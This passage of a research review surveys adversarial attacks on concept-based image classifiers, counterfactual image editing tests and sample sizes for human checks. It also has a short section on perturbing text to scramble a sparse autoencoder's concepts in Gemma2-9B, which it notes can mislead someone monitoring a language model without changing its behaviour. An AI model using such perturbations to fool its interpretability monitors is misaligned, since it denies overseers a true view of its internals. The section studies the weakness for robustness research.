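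Sridhar (2026), in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, studies attacks that change the concept scores themselves, and proposes a defence called SPECTRA. The experiments use 15 of the CUB species and 312 concepts. The class predictor is linear, which means that each species' score is a weighted sum of the concept scores plus a constant. For a linear predictor, a formula gives the smallest change in the concept scores that makes species t draw level with the correct species y:

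(score of y − score of t) / ‖w_y − w_t‖.

Here w_y and w_t are the two species' lists of weights. SPECTRA adds a term to the training objective that rewards large values of this distance.

According to the paper's abstract, the smallest successful change rises from 0.46 to over 4,200 while accuracy stays within 2.2% of the baseline. But the detailed results show that no single model achieved both.

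| Weight of the SPECTRA term | Accuracy | Reported smallest change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.2% | 0.46 |
| 0.004 | 77.3% | 0.58 |
| 0.079 | 70.7% | 1.97 |
| 0.083 | 70.2% | 14.30 |
| 0.100 | 61.6% | 4,249.58 |
| 0.300 | 54.9% | 49,129,937 |

The model with a distance above 4,200 lost 10.6 percentage points of accuracy. The model with a distance of 14.30 lost about two points relative to the baseline, but it was seven points less accurate than the model with a weight of 0.004.

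The largest distances are also impossible if they measure changes in concept scores. All 312 scores lie between 0 and 1, so two lists of scores can differ by at most √312, or about 17.7. A classifier that is right 61.6% of the time on 15 species must give different answers to different pictures. An attacker could therefore change the prediction for any picture by moving its concept scores at most 17.7, to those of a picture that gets another answer. So the smallest successful change can't average 4,249.

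Sridhar calls the measure a "relative" norm but doesn't define it, so the units may be different. Training may also have inflated the formula's result without making the classifier safer. If two species end up with nearly identical weights, the denominator approaches zero and the calculated distance between them becomes very large, even though an attacker could target a third species instead.

#### Was the attack adapted to the defence?

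The attack uses the defended model's own weights, so it is adapted in a narrow sense. But it computes the same distance that SPECTRA trains the model to increase, so a larger distance shows that the training met its objective and is not independent evidence of robustness. An adaptive attack on the whole classifier would search for any pixel change that alters the final class. Sridhar shows two perturbed photographs of albatrosses that fool the undefended model but not the defended one, and two examples are too few to estimate a success rate.

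Sridhar also links concepts to pixels mathematically. If a pixel change of size d can move the concept scores by at most L × d, then a concept change of 14.30 needs a pixel change of at least 14.30/L. This bound is correct, but it is weak when L is large, and L can be very large for a deep network. With L = 100, the guaranteed minimum pixel change is only 0.143. SPECTRA also trains the concept predictor, which may change L. The concept distance grew about 31-fold from the baseline to the model with a distance of 14.30. If L also grew 31-fold, the guarantee for pixels would be no better than before.

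### Recognising classes from descriptions

Peng, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Zero-Shot Learning*, attacked a related kind of classifier that can recognise classes it didn't see in training. It predicts concept values for a picture and chooses the class whose description matches them best, so it could recognise a zebra from "horse-like" and "stripes".

In one study, five steps of a gradient attack on the pixels lowered the accuracy of three classifiers that work through concepts to 0.1% or less on birds, other animals and scenes. On unfamiliar bird species, the accuracy of one of them, ReZSL, fell from 79.4% to 77.5% after one step and to zero after five. The study didn't test standard classifiers, which often do just as badly under attack when undefended.

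The attack was less complete when the pictures could also come from familiar classes. These models tend to favour familiar classes, so developers subtract a fixed penalty from those classes' scores. On the animal pictures, five attack steps lowered ReZSL's combined accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar classes from 71.0% to zero. Choosing a new penalty after the attack brought it back to 33.6%, which shows that the attack had exploited the fixed penalty as well as a weakness in the network. Peng and colleagues then designed an attack on the balance between the two groups, which lowered combined accuracy to 4.1% even with the best penalty.

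The study also attacked the predicted concepts, with and without a requirement to keep the class the same. For ReZSL on unfamiliar birds, the mean squared error of the concept values (in hundredths) was 0.36 before the attack. It rose to 1.07 after ten unrestricted steps, but only to 0.54 when the class had to stay the same. Across the three models and three datasets, the restricted attack increased the error on unfamiliar classes by 14% to 44% as much as the unrestricted one.

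So an attacker can falsify some concepts without changing the class, but far fewer than an unrestricted attacker can. The restricted attack did hardly any more damage after ten steps than after five. Peng and colleagues attribute this to the restriction itself. But the same pattern would appear if the search stalled whenever its next step would change the class, and a better search might do more damage.

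### The same problem in language models

In concept bottleneck models, developers choose the concepts in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that finds candidate concepts in a model after training. Researchers mostly use it on language models, to interpret their activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Given a list of activations h, the autoencoder computes

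z = φ(W_enc h + b_enc) and ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

The list z is much longer than h, but the function φ sets most of the entries in z to zero. Training adjusts the weights W and the constants b so that ĥ reproduces h from the few entries that remain. People add labels such as "medical advice" only after training, by looking at which texts activate each entry.

Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, changed one token (a word or part of a word) of a text and compared the autoencoder's most active entries before and after. Their main test used harmful requests and Gemma2-9B, an openly available language model, with an autoencoder of about 131,000 entries. After changes chosen to cause as much disruption as possible, only about 20% to 30% of the most active entries matched those for the original text. Other changes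 nearly doubled the overlap with the most active entries for an unrelated text.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the underlying activations had changed. They trained a simple classifier on the activations to detect one broad property of a text, such as whether it was harmful or had a positive tone. After the attacks, this classifier missed the property at most 4.5 percentage points more often. They conclude that the attacks didn't substantially alter the language model's internal representations. But activations could shift a lot without affecting one broad property, so the result shows only that the model still represented that property when the list of active concepts had largely changed.

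The researchers also replaced one word with a synonym, without searching for a harmful one. This alone reduced the overlap by about 27% to 34%, depending on the model and autoencoder. Some of the reduction may be appropriate, since synonyms can differ in tone or meaning. None of the individual concepts the researchers selected switched on or off, so the instability affected the list as a whole more than those concepts.

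A language model's output usually doesn't depend on the sparse autoencoder used to interpret it, so an attack on the autoencoder's concepts can mislead someone who is monitoring the model without changing what the model does. In a concept bottleneck model, the class does depend on the concepts, which limits how far an attacker can falsify them without changing the class.

### Which disagreements remain?

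| Study | What changed | What the study measured | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-Based Models* | Pixels, with the class held fixed | Concepts | Other concept bottleneck models |
| Rasheed and colleagues | Pixels | Class | Standard networks |
| Sridhar | Concept scores inside the classifier | Class | The same design without the defence |
| Peng and colleagues | Pixels | Class and concepts | Other zero-shot models |
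| Li and colleagues | One token of text | Concepts and one broad property | The original text |
| Zhang and colleagues | Latent code or the generator's concepts | Mainly class | Standard classifier |

The best-known conflict, between the first two rows, is only apparent, because the two studies measured different things. One found that concepts are easy to falsify while the class stays the same, and the other found that the class is harder to change than in a standard network. Both findings can be true of the same model. Zhang and colleagues attribute the conflict partly to different kinds of perturbation, but both studies perturbed pixels, so the difference in measurement is enough to explain it.

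Sridhar's claim that ordinary concept bottleneck models are highly vulnerable doesn't contradict Rasheed and colleagues either. Sridhar's main attack needs access to the concept scores inside the classifier, while theirs could only change the image's pixels.

Researchers have not settled whether a concept layer makes the class harder to change. The advantage that Rasheed and colleagues found under pixel attacks could be real or come from weak gradients. Zhang and colleagues got opposite rankings on different versions of one dataset's classification task, even though they used the same threat model (concept edits) and measure (certified radius). Stating the threat model and measure therefore can't resolve every difference between results.

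The effect of the training method is also uncertain. Rasheed and colleagues found that class predictions were most stable after sequential training. The same was true of concepts under erasure attacks, but confounding attacks on knee X-rays gave the opposite result.

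## How do we know what an edit changed, and what the right answer now is?

A changed prediction after a concept edit is hard to interpret unless the tester knows whether the edit changed only the named concept and whether the image's oracle label stayed the same. Zhang and colleagues report a prediction flip rate, which can't answer either question because it involves no human labels.

### Changes nobody asked for

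Suppose most bearded people in a generator's training photographs are older than the people without beards. The generator may learn beards and wrinkles as a single pattern, so adding a beard to a young face also adds wrinkles. Researchers call this entanglement. If a classifier then changes its prediction, the tester can't tell whether the beard or the wrinkles caused the change.

Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models*, measured entanglement with coloured versions of the MNIST digits. They trained the same kind of image editor on two datasets, one with random colours and one where each digit had its own narrow range of colours, then used it to change the digit and keep the colour. After training on random colours, the new picture's colour was off by an average of 1.29% of the colour scale, which is about the error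 of the network that measured it. After training on correlated colours, it was off by 10.74%. The requested digit appeared in at least 97% of the pictures in both cases, so checking only the digit would have missed the problem.

Showing the editor rare combinations more often during training can help, but only if the data contains some. In a third training set, 1% of the digits had random colours. Repeating those examples more often cut the average colour error from 8.52% to 2.31%, although the 8.52% figure varied a lot between training runs. When the data had no such examples, rebalancing it cut the error only from 10.74% to 6.38%.

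The best way to find out which concept a classifier relies on is to test it on a combination that rarely or never occurs in the data, such as a familiar bird with an unfamiliar wing colour. But an editor is also most likely to get such a picture wrong. This problem disappears when the data include every combination. Monteiro and colleagues also used 480,000 computer-drawn scenes covering every combination of six properties, and both editors they trained could change one property without disturbing the others.

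Some combinations of concepts are impossible in any dataset. If a vocabulary lists "plain wing" and "striped wing" separately, switching only one of them can produce a description with both or neither. Zhang and colleagues' random swaps don't exclude such contradictions.

An editing tool can also leave traces unrelated to any concept, such as smoother texture, a slight colour shift or a smear where an object used to be. A classifier can react to these traces even if people don't notice them.

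### Checking the finished picture

#### Concept classifiers

A separate classifier can predict each listed concept before and after the edit, which shows whether the intended concept changed and whether the others stayed the same. This classifier should not be used to train the editor, because an editor can learn to change a particular classifier's predictions without making the change visible to people.

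A concept classifier can also learn the same misleading correlations as the editor. Monteiro and colleagues' digit classifier was 99.18% accurate when trained on randomly coloured digits, but 90.67% accurate when trained on the set in which 99% of digits had their usual colour. Rebalancing the training data raised this to 96.70%. Even the weaker classifiers ranked the editors in nearly the same order, so an imperfect classifier may be good enough for choosing an editor. It is less useful for deciding whether a particular edit worked, and it can't detect a change in a property that nobody listed.

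#### Where the picture changed

Another check compares the original and edited pictures pixel by pixel to see whether the changes are in the right place. In *EDCT-Bench*, Ding, Vasa and colleagues (2026) use this check in a test of vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures. They ask a model to explain its answer, edit a feature the explanation mentions, and ask the question again.

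To check an edit, one network finds the target object and another traces its outline. A program then aligns the original and edited pictures and marks every pixel where colour, edges or local structure differ by more than a set amount. The edit passes if more than 10% of the target region and less than 30% of the rest of the picture have changed.

These limits are loose. If the target covers a tenth of the picture, an edit can pass even when the changed pixels inside the target make up little more than 1% of the whole picture and those outside it make up almost 27%. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026), a study that removes single objects from photographs, is stricter. It allows at most 20% of the picture to change and requires at least half of the changed pixels to lie within the object to be removed.

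Under the stricter rule, only 35.5% of 8,000 candidates from one dataset and 41.1% of 6,000 from another passed all the filters. The requirement about the object's location rejected about half of the pairs that reached it. Some of these may have been good edits where the software outlined the wrong object. The pictures that passed probably overrepresent small, distinct objects that are easy to remove, so results on them may not apply to other objects.

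Neither rule checks what the change was. An edit that paints a wing green instead of blue still passes. So does an edit that changes both the wing and the bill, if the outline covers the whole bird. A correct edit can also fail, because removing a lamp should change the light across the room.

Ding and colleagues compared their automatic check with two people's judgements of 128 edits. The check agreed with one person on 115 edits and with the other on 122, while the two people agreed with each other on 111. If every judgement was a simple yes or no, both people contradicted the check on only one edit. These totals don't show how many bad edits the check caught. If nearly all 128 edits were good, a check that accepted everything would have scored about as well.

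#### Human raters

People can judge whether the requested change is visible and whether anything else looks different. In the object-removal study, the researchers inspected 141 random examples and found both the edit and its description correct in 124 (87.9%). Three other people each judged 60 pairs. They considered the removal successful in 93.3% of their judgements and the question still sensible in 86.1%.

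Human raters can miss faint traces that affect a classifier, and most people can't identify 200 bird species. Raters who have read the edit instruction may also look only for the requested change, so it is better to ask them what is different before showing them the instruction.

### Asking the editor to change nothing

Monteiro and colleagues derive three requirements for an image editor from Judea Pearl's theory of causation. An editor told to change nothing should return the same picture (composition), a requested change must appear (effectiveness), and reversing that change should restore the original, provided the original can be recovered at all (reversibility).

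Repeating the no-change edit makes gradual damage easier to see. With one of Monteiro and colleagues' digit editors, the picture was 5.98 units from the original on their pixel-distance scale after one no-change edit, and 17.36 after ten. A new picture that shared only the digit and colour with the original was 19.04 units away, so ten edits had removed nearly everything that made the handwriting distinctive.

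*Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) proposes a stricter test: the result of several edits must not depend on their order. For example, switching a bird's wing colour and then its belly colour should produce the same picture as making those edits in reverse.

These requirements are only useful together. *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) points out that an editor that always returns the original picture gets perfect scores for composition and reversibility. When Monteiro and colleagues included such an editor in their digit test, its pictures showed the requested digit only 10.50% of the time.

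A real editor may have to trade preserving the original image against making the requested change. Monteiro and colleagues' face editor could keep all 42 layers of information from the original photograph or only eight. With all 42, the distance after a no-change edit was 3.66, and the score for making the requested change to a smile was 0.848, where 1 is perfect. With eight, the score rose to 0.933, but the distance rose to 20.89.

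#### How often does the model's answer change anyway?

Pixel distances can't show whether a model reacts to traces the editor leaves. The object-removal study measured this directly with 500 photograph-statement pairs. A vision-language model, Qwen3.5-9B, judged whether each photograph supported the statement, contradicted it or did neither. The study used the same editor either to remove an object or to preserve everything.

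| How the model answers | Answer changed after a no-change edit | Answer changed after an object removal |
|---|---|---|
| Answers first, then explains | 3.6% | 9.4% |
| Reasons in writing first | 8.0% | 13.8% |

Removing an object had a larger effect than the editing process alone, but the process also changed answers. When the model reasoned before answering, no-change edits changed 58% as many answers as removals did. A tester who attributed every changed answer to the missing object could therefore greatly overestimate its effect.

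Subtracting the rates leaves 5.8 percentage points in both rows, but this is only a rough estimate of the effect of removing the object. A no-change edit has no hole to fill, so it may leave fewer traces than a removal.

In the same study, a language model sorted the removed objects by whether they were relevant to the statement. When Qwen3.5-9B answered first, removing a relevant object shifted about 12% of its probability between answers, and removing an irrelevant one shifted about 5%. The 500 no-change edits shifted 3.5%. The samples differ, and some of the objects labeled irrelevant may have mattered. Still, the comparison is a reason to include a harmless edit of similar size as well as a no-change edit.

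### When the answer should change

Even a perfect edit doesn't settle whether a changed prediction is wrong. Suppose a tester repaints the wings of 100 birds, all of which a classifier had identified correctly. For 60 of them, wing colour varies within the species, so the oracle label stays the same. The other 40 now look like a different species. These invented results show what might happen:

| | Prediction kept | Prediction changed |
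|---|---|---|
| Oracle label kept | 55 correct | 5 wrong |
| Oracle label changed | 15 wrong | 22 correct, 3 wrong |

The three wrong answers in the last cell are birds for which the classifier changed its prediction, but to yet another species.

The prediction flip rate is 5 + 22 + 3, or 30%. The true error rate is 5 + 15 + 3, or 23%. Only eight birds count toward both rates. The other 22 changed predictions are correct, and the other 15 errors are unchanged predictions. Those 15 errors are the concept-edit version of the invariance examples found in pixel tests.

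Ranking classifiers by flip rate could therefore put them in the wrong order. On these 100 birds, a perfect classifier would have a flip rate of 40% and an error rate of zero, while a classifier that ignored the wings would have a flip rate of zero and an error rate of 40%.

The two rates are equal if the classifier starts with the right answer and no edit changes the oracle label. A tester could aim for the second condition by switching only concepts that vary within a species. That makes the flip rate meaningful, but the test can no longer detect when a classifier ignores a feature it should use.

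Some pictures have no right answer. A bird with an invented combination of colours might match no known species, and people could reasonably disagree about its label. Testers should count such cases separately, because including them in the table would create errors that depend only on which label the tester chose.

#### Deciding the new label

An unchanged answer can be right even after the editor has removed evidence for it. Ding and colleagues give the example of a model that recognises a car by its headlights, tyres and windscreen. If the headlights disappear, the object is still a car, so the model may keep its answer, but its explanation should no longer include the headlights. The researchers therefore score the answer and the explanation separately.

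In one of their examples, a model called a cat a domestic shorthair because of its coat. After the editor gave the cat Siamese markings, the model changed its answer to Siamese, which counted as correct. In another, the editor was told to replace a rugby ball on a tee with a round football. The model still answered "rugby" and described the ball as oval, which counted as a failure. If the ball really was round, the explanation was wrong, although the tee might still have been a reason to answer "rugby".

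A language model makes these decisions, and its instructions contain only text. It reads the question, the edit instructions, and the tested model's answers and explanations, so it has to assume the edits worked. If the editor had left the oval ball in place, a correct description of the ball would count as an error. The check on where the picture changed doesn't fully prevent this, because it doesn't identify the new shape.

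The two human annotators agreed on 88 of the 100 edits that both could score. The language model agreed with the first annotator on 86 of those 100, and with the second on 99 of the 112 edits that the second could score. These rates suggest that the language model judges valid edits about as well as a person does. But the annotators scored only edits they considered valid, so the comparison doesn't show how the language model handles failed ones.

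### A protocol for testing an edit

Each step below produces a comparison that helps to explain a changed prediction. The classifier should see every version of the picture.

| Step | What the tester does | Confusion it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited reconstruction | Encodes the photograph and generates it again without using the editing controls | Blaming the edit for an error that comes from reconstruction |
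| No-change edit | Runs the whole editing process with an instruction to preserve everything | Mistaking a reaction to the tool's usual traces for a reaction to the concept |
| Single edit | Switches one concept and checks the others | Mixing the effects of several requested changes, which may cancel out |
| Random edit of equal size | Changes a randomly chosen feature that doesn't affect the label, over a similar area and by a similar amount | Mistaking a reaction to any visible edit for a reaction to this concept |
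| Human labels on a sample | Asks people what changed and which label now fits | Counting failed edits as tests, or correct changes of prediction as errors |

The first two steps differ for an editor that takes written instructions, because an instruction to preserve everything still runs the full editing process. With a simpler editor, they may be the same operation.

The random edit is the hardest to match because two edits can cover the same number of pixels but differ greatly in how much they affect a classifier. If the edit under test repaints part of a bird, changing a patch of sky is a poor control. Another harmless change to the bird would be better. Several random edits per picture are also more informative than one.

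The tester should compare predictions across versions of the same photograph instead of only subtracting average rates. If a no-change edit already changes the prediction, that photograph provides little evidence about the wing's effect. If the tester excludes all such photographs, the remaining ones will be those on which the classifier is most stable, so the tester should also report how many were excluded.

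The sample for human labeling should come from all attempted edits, including those that automatic filters rejected. Raters should label the edited picture before they see the original, and they shouldn't know what the classifier predicted. For bird pictures, at least some raters need to be able to recognize the species.

### How many pictures do people have to check?

If people have to check the results, an automated test may seem pointless. But they only need to check a random sample. For an expected rate p and a margin of error m, the approximate sample size for a 95% confidence interval is

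n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m².

Here p could be the share of failed edits or the classifier's true error rate.

| Expected rate | Within 10 points | Within 5 points | Within 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35 | 139 | 385 |
| 20% | 62 | 246 | 683 |
| 50% | 97 | 385 | 1,068 |

A sample of 385 pictures is therefore enough to estimate any rate to within about five percentage points. The required sample size is nearly the same whether the automated test has produced ten thousand pictures or a million. If three people each spend 30 seconds on every sampled picture, the work takes a little under ten person-hours.

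The formula is unreliable for small samples with rates near 0% or 100%, where the Wilson interval, which Ding and colleagues use, works better. Their automatic score matched the annotators' shared judgement in 83 of 88 cases, or 94.3%, with an interval from 87.4% to 97.5%. For the object-removal study, where 124 of 141 examples were correct, the same method gives an interval of about 82% to 92%. This interval is narrow enough to show that bad examples are a real problem, but too wide to correct for them when two classifiers differ by only one or two percentage points.

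Comparing classifiers takes more labels. Suppose we test two classifiers on the same pictures, and only one of them is right on 10% of the pictures. Measuring the difference between their error rates to within two percentage points takes about 960 pictures. Many of the differences between Zhang and colleagues' classifiers were only a few points, so 100 pictures would have been too few to tell reliably which one made more errors.

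The formula also assumes the pictures are independent. In one of the object-removal datasets, 2,466 pairs came from only 561 photographs. A tester learns less from ten edits of one photograph than from edits of ten different photographs, so it is safer to sample photographs first and then check one edit of each.

Labels can be reused when the edits don't depend on the classifier. Once people have agreed on the species of a repainted bird, the label can be used to test any number of classifiers. Reuse works less well for attacks that search for a particular classifier's mistakes, or for Ding and colleagues' test, which bases its edits on each model's own explanations. Both can produce new pictures for each classifier, and those pictures need new labels.

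A larger sample reduces only the uncertainty due to chance. If raters disagree about one picture in eight, as Ding and colleagues' annotators did when scoring answers and explanations, checking ten times as many pictures won't settle which rater is right. Clearer instructions or more expert raters might.

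## What do concept edits of real photographs reveal about current models?

All the birds in Zhang and colleagues' tests came from one generator with a short list of concepts. Newer software can edit almost any photograph by following a written instruction, such as "change the colour of the car from red to blue", so the tester doesn't need a special generator or a fixed list of concepts.

### From an instruction to a test result

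A typical test has five steps.

1. The tester chooses an attribute, such as an object's colour.
2. A person or a language model writes an edit instruction.
3. An editor, nowadays usually based on a diffusion model, carries it out.
4. Software, people or both discard failed edits.
5. The tester compares the model's accuracy before and after the edit.

*Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* (2026) shows how cheap the editing has become. For each photograph with a multiple-choice question, a model picks a wrong option that one local edit could make true and writes the editing instruction, so the correct answer after a successful edit is known in advance. The editor succeeded on 4,396 of 5,079 attempts (86.6%), which took about 17 hours and cost about 643 yuan. Such success rates depend on how strictly the edits are checked.

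*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) uses an image model to change the colours of animals, the shapes of road signs and the positions of objects. For a fair baseline, it also uses the same model to regenerate source photographs without changing the correct answer, so that both sets of pictures carry the model's traces. The rejected edits suggest that image models tend to produce familiar combinations, although some edits were rejected for ambiguity or poor quality. If so, the remaining pictures may underrepresent the unusual combinations the test is meant to cover.

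### Early tests with noise and new backgrounds

The RIVAL-10 photographs that Zhang and colleagues used come from an earlier study of which parts of a picture classifiers rely on. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, paid workers to outline the object in each photograph. They then added noise to either the object or the background. If a_fg is the accuracy with a noisy object, a_bg the accuracy with a noisy background and ā their average, the relative foreground sensitivity is

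(a_bg − a_fg) / (2 × min(ā, 1 − ā)).

A classifier with 60% accuracy under object noise and 80% under background noise scores 0.2 / 0.6, or about 0.33. A negative score means background noise lowers accuracy more. Most classifiers depended more on the object, but for ships and birds they often depended more on the background. Noise can show which region matters to a classifier, but not how the classifier would respond to a different wing colour or a smaller bird.

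In *ImageNet-E*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) used a diffusion model to edit 4,352 ImageNet photographs of animals, changing the background or the animal's size, position or direction. A more complex background lowered the tested classifiers' accuracy by 9.23 percentage points on average, and shrinking the animal to 5% of the picture lowered it by 18.34 points. As a control, the researchers added noise to each photograph and removed it without making an edit, which lowered an ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy by only 1.97 points. They also found that training a ResNet-50 with randomly replaced backgrounds raised its accuracy on the standard ImageNet test from 77.5% to 79.0%.

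Two later benchmarks made more use of text. LANCE (2023) edits real test photographs by changing their descriptions, and ImageNet-D (2024) uses prompts to synthesise objects with varied backgrounds, textures and materials. ImageNet-E needs an outline of each object and covers only a few kinds of change, whereas current image editors can follow a much wider range of instructions. The newer tests also add automatic checks or search for the edits that cause failures.

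### Does training against pixel attacks help?

ImageNet-E directly compares an ordinary ResNet-50 with one hardened against pixel attacks. Except in the first row, the figures are percentage points of accuracy lost.

| Test | Ordinary | Hardened |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unedited photographs | 92.69% | 81.96% |
| Noise added and removed, no edit | 1.97 | 0.66 |
| Simpler background | 7.30 | 4.75 |
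| More complex background | 13.35 | 13.62 |
| Background from another photograph | 13.34 | 15.25 |
| Animal shrunk to 5% of the picture | 21.26 | 25.51 |
| Shrunken animal moved at random | 26.46 | 32.51 |
| Average over all ten edits | 15.72 | 18.99 |

On average, the hardened network lost more accuracy than the unhardened one, and it started from a lower accuracy. It lost less in the control, where the changes are most like a faint pixel perturbation, and with simpler backgrounds. Li, Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in other network designs. The loss also grew with the pixel budget used in training.

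They conclude that this training can harm robustness to changed attributes, but the cause could be the hardened network's lower accuracy before editing. CLIP, used without training on ImageNet labels, started at an accuracy similar to the hardened network's (80.01%) and lost almost the same amount (19.06 points). A fairer test would compare hardened and ordinary networks that are equally accurate on unedited photographs.

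Moayeri and colleagues found that hardened ResNets depended relatively more on the background than ordinary ResNets did. This fits the larger losses on most of the background edits, although they tested the models with noise rather than edits.

*SemanticAdv* (2019) edited facial attributes to attack a hardened face-recognition network that had to identify ten people. The network's accuracy was 86.7% on unaltered photographs, 46.7% under a pixel attack and 10% under the attribute attack, which is no better than guessing. But these percentages correspond to 26, 14 and 3 correct answers out of 30, so the test set was probably tiny. The attribute attack also had no comparable limit on pixel changes, so the figures don't show which kind of change is more harmful at equal strength.

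#### Do the two rankings agree?

Of the two ResNets, the hardened one does better under pixel attacks but worse after most edits. The trend with the training budget suggests that the two tests also rank hardened networks differently, but Li, Chen and colleagues present this trend as a curve, not as a rank correlation between the tests.

In conventionally trained networks, robustness to pixel changes and robustness to edits may partly go together. Across the 14 such networks in ImageNet-E's main results, the rank correlation between accuracy on unedited photographs and resistance to edits works out at about 0.88. Linsley and colleagues found a correlation of 0.70 between accuracy and the size of the pixel change needed to fool a network. If both figures held for the same set of networks, the correlation between the pixel and edit rankings would be at least about 0.28. The studies used different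 networks, so the figures give only a reason to expect some agreement. This reasoning does not extend to hardened networks, because hardening raises pixel robustness while lowering ordinary accuracy.

All this evidence predates the networks that now lead the pixel-perturbation benchmarks. Those networks may classify edited images more accurately, because the best of them are much more accurate on unchanged images.

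### Edits for models that label every pixel

A segmentation model assigns each pixel a class, such as bus or road. Labelling new test pictures by hand is slow, so Yin, Li and colleagues built Gen4Seg, a pipeline that reuses the labels of existing photographs (*Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing*, 2026).

The pipeline changes an object's appearance by having one model describe the photograph and a language model alter one attribute in the description. A diffusion model then edits the picture, using the original label map to keep the shapes in place. For edits to a single object, the pipeline also restores the original content outside that object's outline. To change an object's size or position, it transforms the object and its label together, then fills the gap.

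Yin and colleagues applied this to two standard datasets, Pascal VOC and COCO-Stuff, and tested 13 models from 2017 to 2024. They scored each model by dividing the area where the predicted and correct regions overlap by the total area the two cover, then averaging over classes. The table gives the average points lost on this 0-to-100 scale, with the loss as a share of the starting score in brackets. The starting score comes from reconstructed pictures in the first four rows and from the original pictures in the last two.

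| Change | Pascal VOC | COCO-Stuff |
|---|---|---|
| Object colour | 2.7 (3%) | 2.0 (4%) |
| Object material | 23.2 (28%) | 4.7 (11%) |
| Weather | 3.6 (4%) | 6.4 (15%) |
| Picture style | 7.0 (8%) | 8.3 (19%) |
| Object size, setting 0.4 | 3.1 (4%) | 3.5 (15%) |
| Object position, setting 0.4 | 3.3 (5%) | 2.0 (8%) |

The paper's claim that material changes do the most damage to all models holds only on Pascal VOC, since style and weather changes do more damage on COCO-Stuff. Some of the damage from material changes may also come from colour. The researchers acknowledge that turning an object into wood can also turn it brown, though colour edits alone do little damage.

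Newer models handle changes in appearance better than older ones. On Pascal images with altered materials, PSPNet (2017) lost 41% of its baseline score, while CATSeg (2024) lost 17%. This advantage largely disappears when objects shrink or move. Standard data augmentations gave mixed results. AugMix, for example, raised a model's score on reconstructed images from 87.52 to 91.58 but lowered its score on images with altered materials from 61.52 to 56.79.

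The filters may hide some failures. Gen4Seg runs a separate segmentation model on each edited picture and excludes pixels where that model's error is more than twice the average for that class on real photographs. This removes badly drawn areas, but it can also remove a well-drawn wooden bus that segmentation models fail to recognise. Although the researchers chose the limit to avoid excluding too many informative pixels, the true losses could be larger than the table shows.

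### A search that follows the failures

Gen4Seg tests every model on the same set of changes. SeFaR (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, *SEFAR*, 2026) uses a model's failures to choose what to change next.

The user begins with a requirement, such as "if a vehicle is within 10 metres, in front and in the same lane, do not accelerate". It consists of a condition φₓ on the picture and a condition φᵧ on the model's output. Testing starts from pictures where the model N meets the requirement. If Δ(x, f) is picture x after an edit to feature f, the edit reveals a failure when

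φₓ(Δ(x, f)) holds but φᵧ(N(Δ(x, f))) does not.

In the example, the vehicle is still close in front, but the model now accelerates.

The user also supplies trees of features that should not affect the requirement. "Vehicle in front" might branch into type and colour, and type into truck, bus and sedan. The user can mark options as mutually exclusive, which rules out contradictory descriptions, and can leave a branch open to unlisted features. An expert has to check that the features are irrelevant to the requirement. For example, if the requirement concerned a stopped school bus, it would no longer apply if the bus were changed into a sedan.

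The search then works in rounds.

1. SeFaR edits a broad feature, such as the vehicle in front, and records the edits that cause failures.
2. A vision-language model compares each failed picture with its original and describes the differences. It can name features outside the user's tree.
3. A program groups similar descriptions, such as "blue" and "dark blue", and selects the most common groups.
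4. The next round tests those narrower features, separately or together, and drops or postpones features that caused few or no failures.

A colour can be common among the failures simply because the editor uses it often, so it matters to test a feature separately. In the driving example, the search began with colour in general and then singled out green, blue and teal, although teal was not in the user's tree.

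#### What the search found

Mozumder and colleagues tested three models: a ResNet-34 that outputs steering and acceleration, a YOLOv8 detector for a NASA rover, and a DeepLabV3 segmentation model for finding rocks on Mars. Only the rock segmentation test started from real photographs. The other two started from generated images, and the generators for the driving test were trained on simulator images. For each requirement, they took 100 images and edited each one ten times per feature.

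| Requirement | Edit | Share of edits causing failure |
|---|---|---|
| Do not accelerate towards a close vehicle | Vehicle becomes green | 39.7% |
| | Vehicle becomes blue | 11.3% |
| | Vehicle becomes a truck | 10.5% |
| | Vehicle becomes a green truck | 25.5% |
| Accelerate at a green light when the road is clear | Background in general | 63.7% |
| | Lighting | 19.2% |
| Do not steer left from the leftmost lane | Background in general | 90.3% |
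| | Lighting | 29.1% |
| | Traffic-light pole | 26.7% |
| | Lighting and traffic-light pole | 51.3% |
| Detect big rocks on Mars | Dust storm | 2.4% |
| | Strong winds, or sun glare | 0% |

The paper concludes that combined changes make failures more likely. The lighting and the pole do cause more failures together than either does alone, but the combined rate would be about 48% even if their effects were independent, so the evidence for an interaction is weak. For the vehicle, the combination caused fewer failures than the colour green alone.

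Some of the failures may be invalid. Separate classifiers judged that 93.4% of edited pictures overall, and 91.3% of the driving pictures, still met the requirement's condition. The results for blue vehicles and trucks are less secure than the result for green ones, because their failure rates of 10% or 11% are close to the 8.7% of driving pictures that may be invalid. For the green-light requirement, 84.3% of pictures were judged valid after a background edit. Even if every invalid picture caused a failure, about 48% of the edits would still have caused valid failures. Mozumder and colleagues inspected some of the rejected pictures and concluded that the classifiers had been too strict, but they concede that the green light was sometimes hard to see even in the starting picture.

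The requirements also detect errors in only one direction. Background edits never made the driving model accelerate towards a close vehicle, but they often stopped it from accelerating at a green light. A model that accelerates less in unfamiliar surroundings would produce both results.

In the paper's headline result, 16.3% of tests revealed a failure. This figure excludes five of the 12 combinations of requirement and feature tree because the first round of edits found no failures in them. It is therefore an average over combinations already known to produce failures, not an estimate of how often these models fail after an edit.

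### Vision-language models

Tests of vision-language models often use pictures that conflict with what people expect. *CDH-Bench* (2026) compared eight models on such pictures and on matched ordinary ones, using yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. Seven of the eight were less accurate overall on the unexpected pictures. This is consistent with models relying partly on what is usual instead of what the picture shows.

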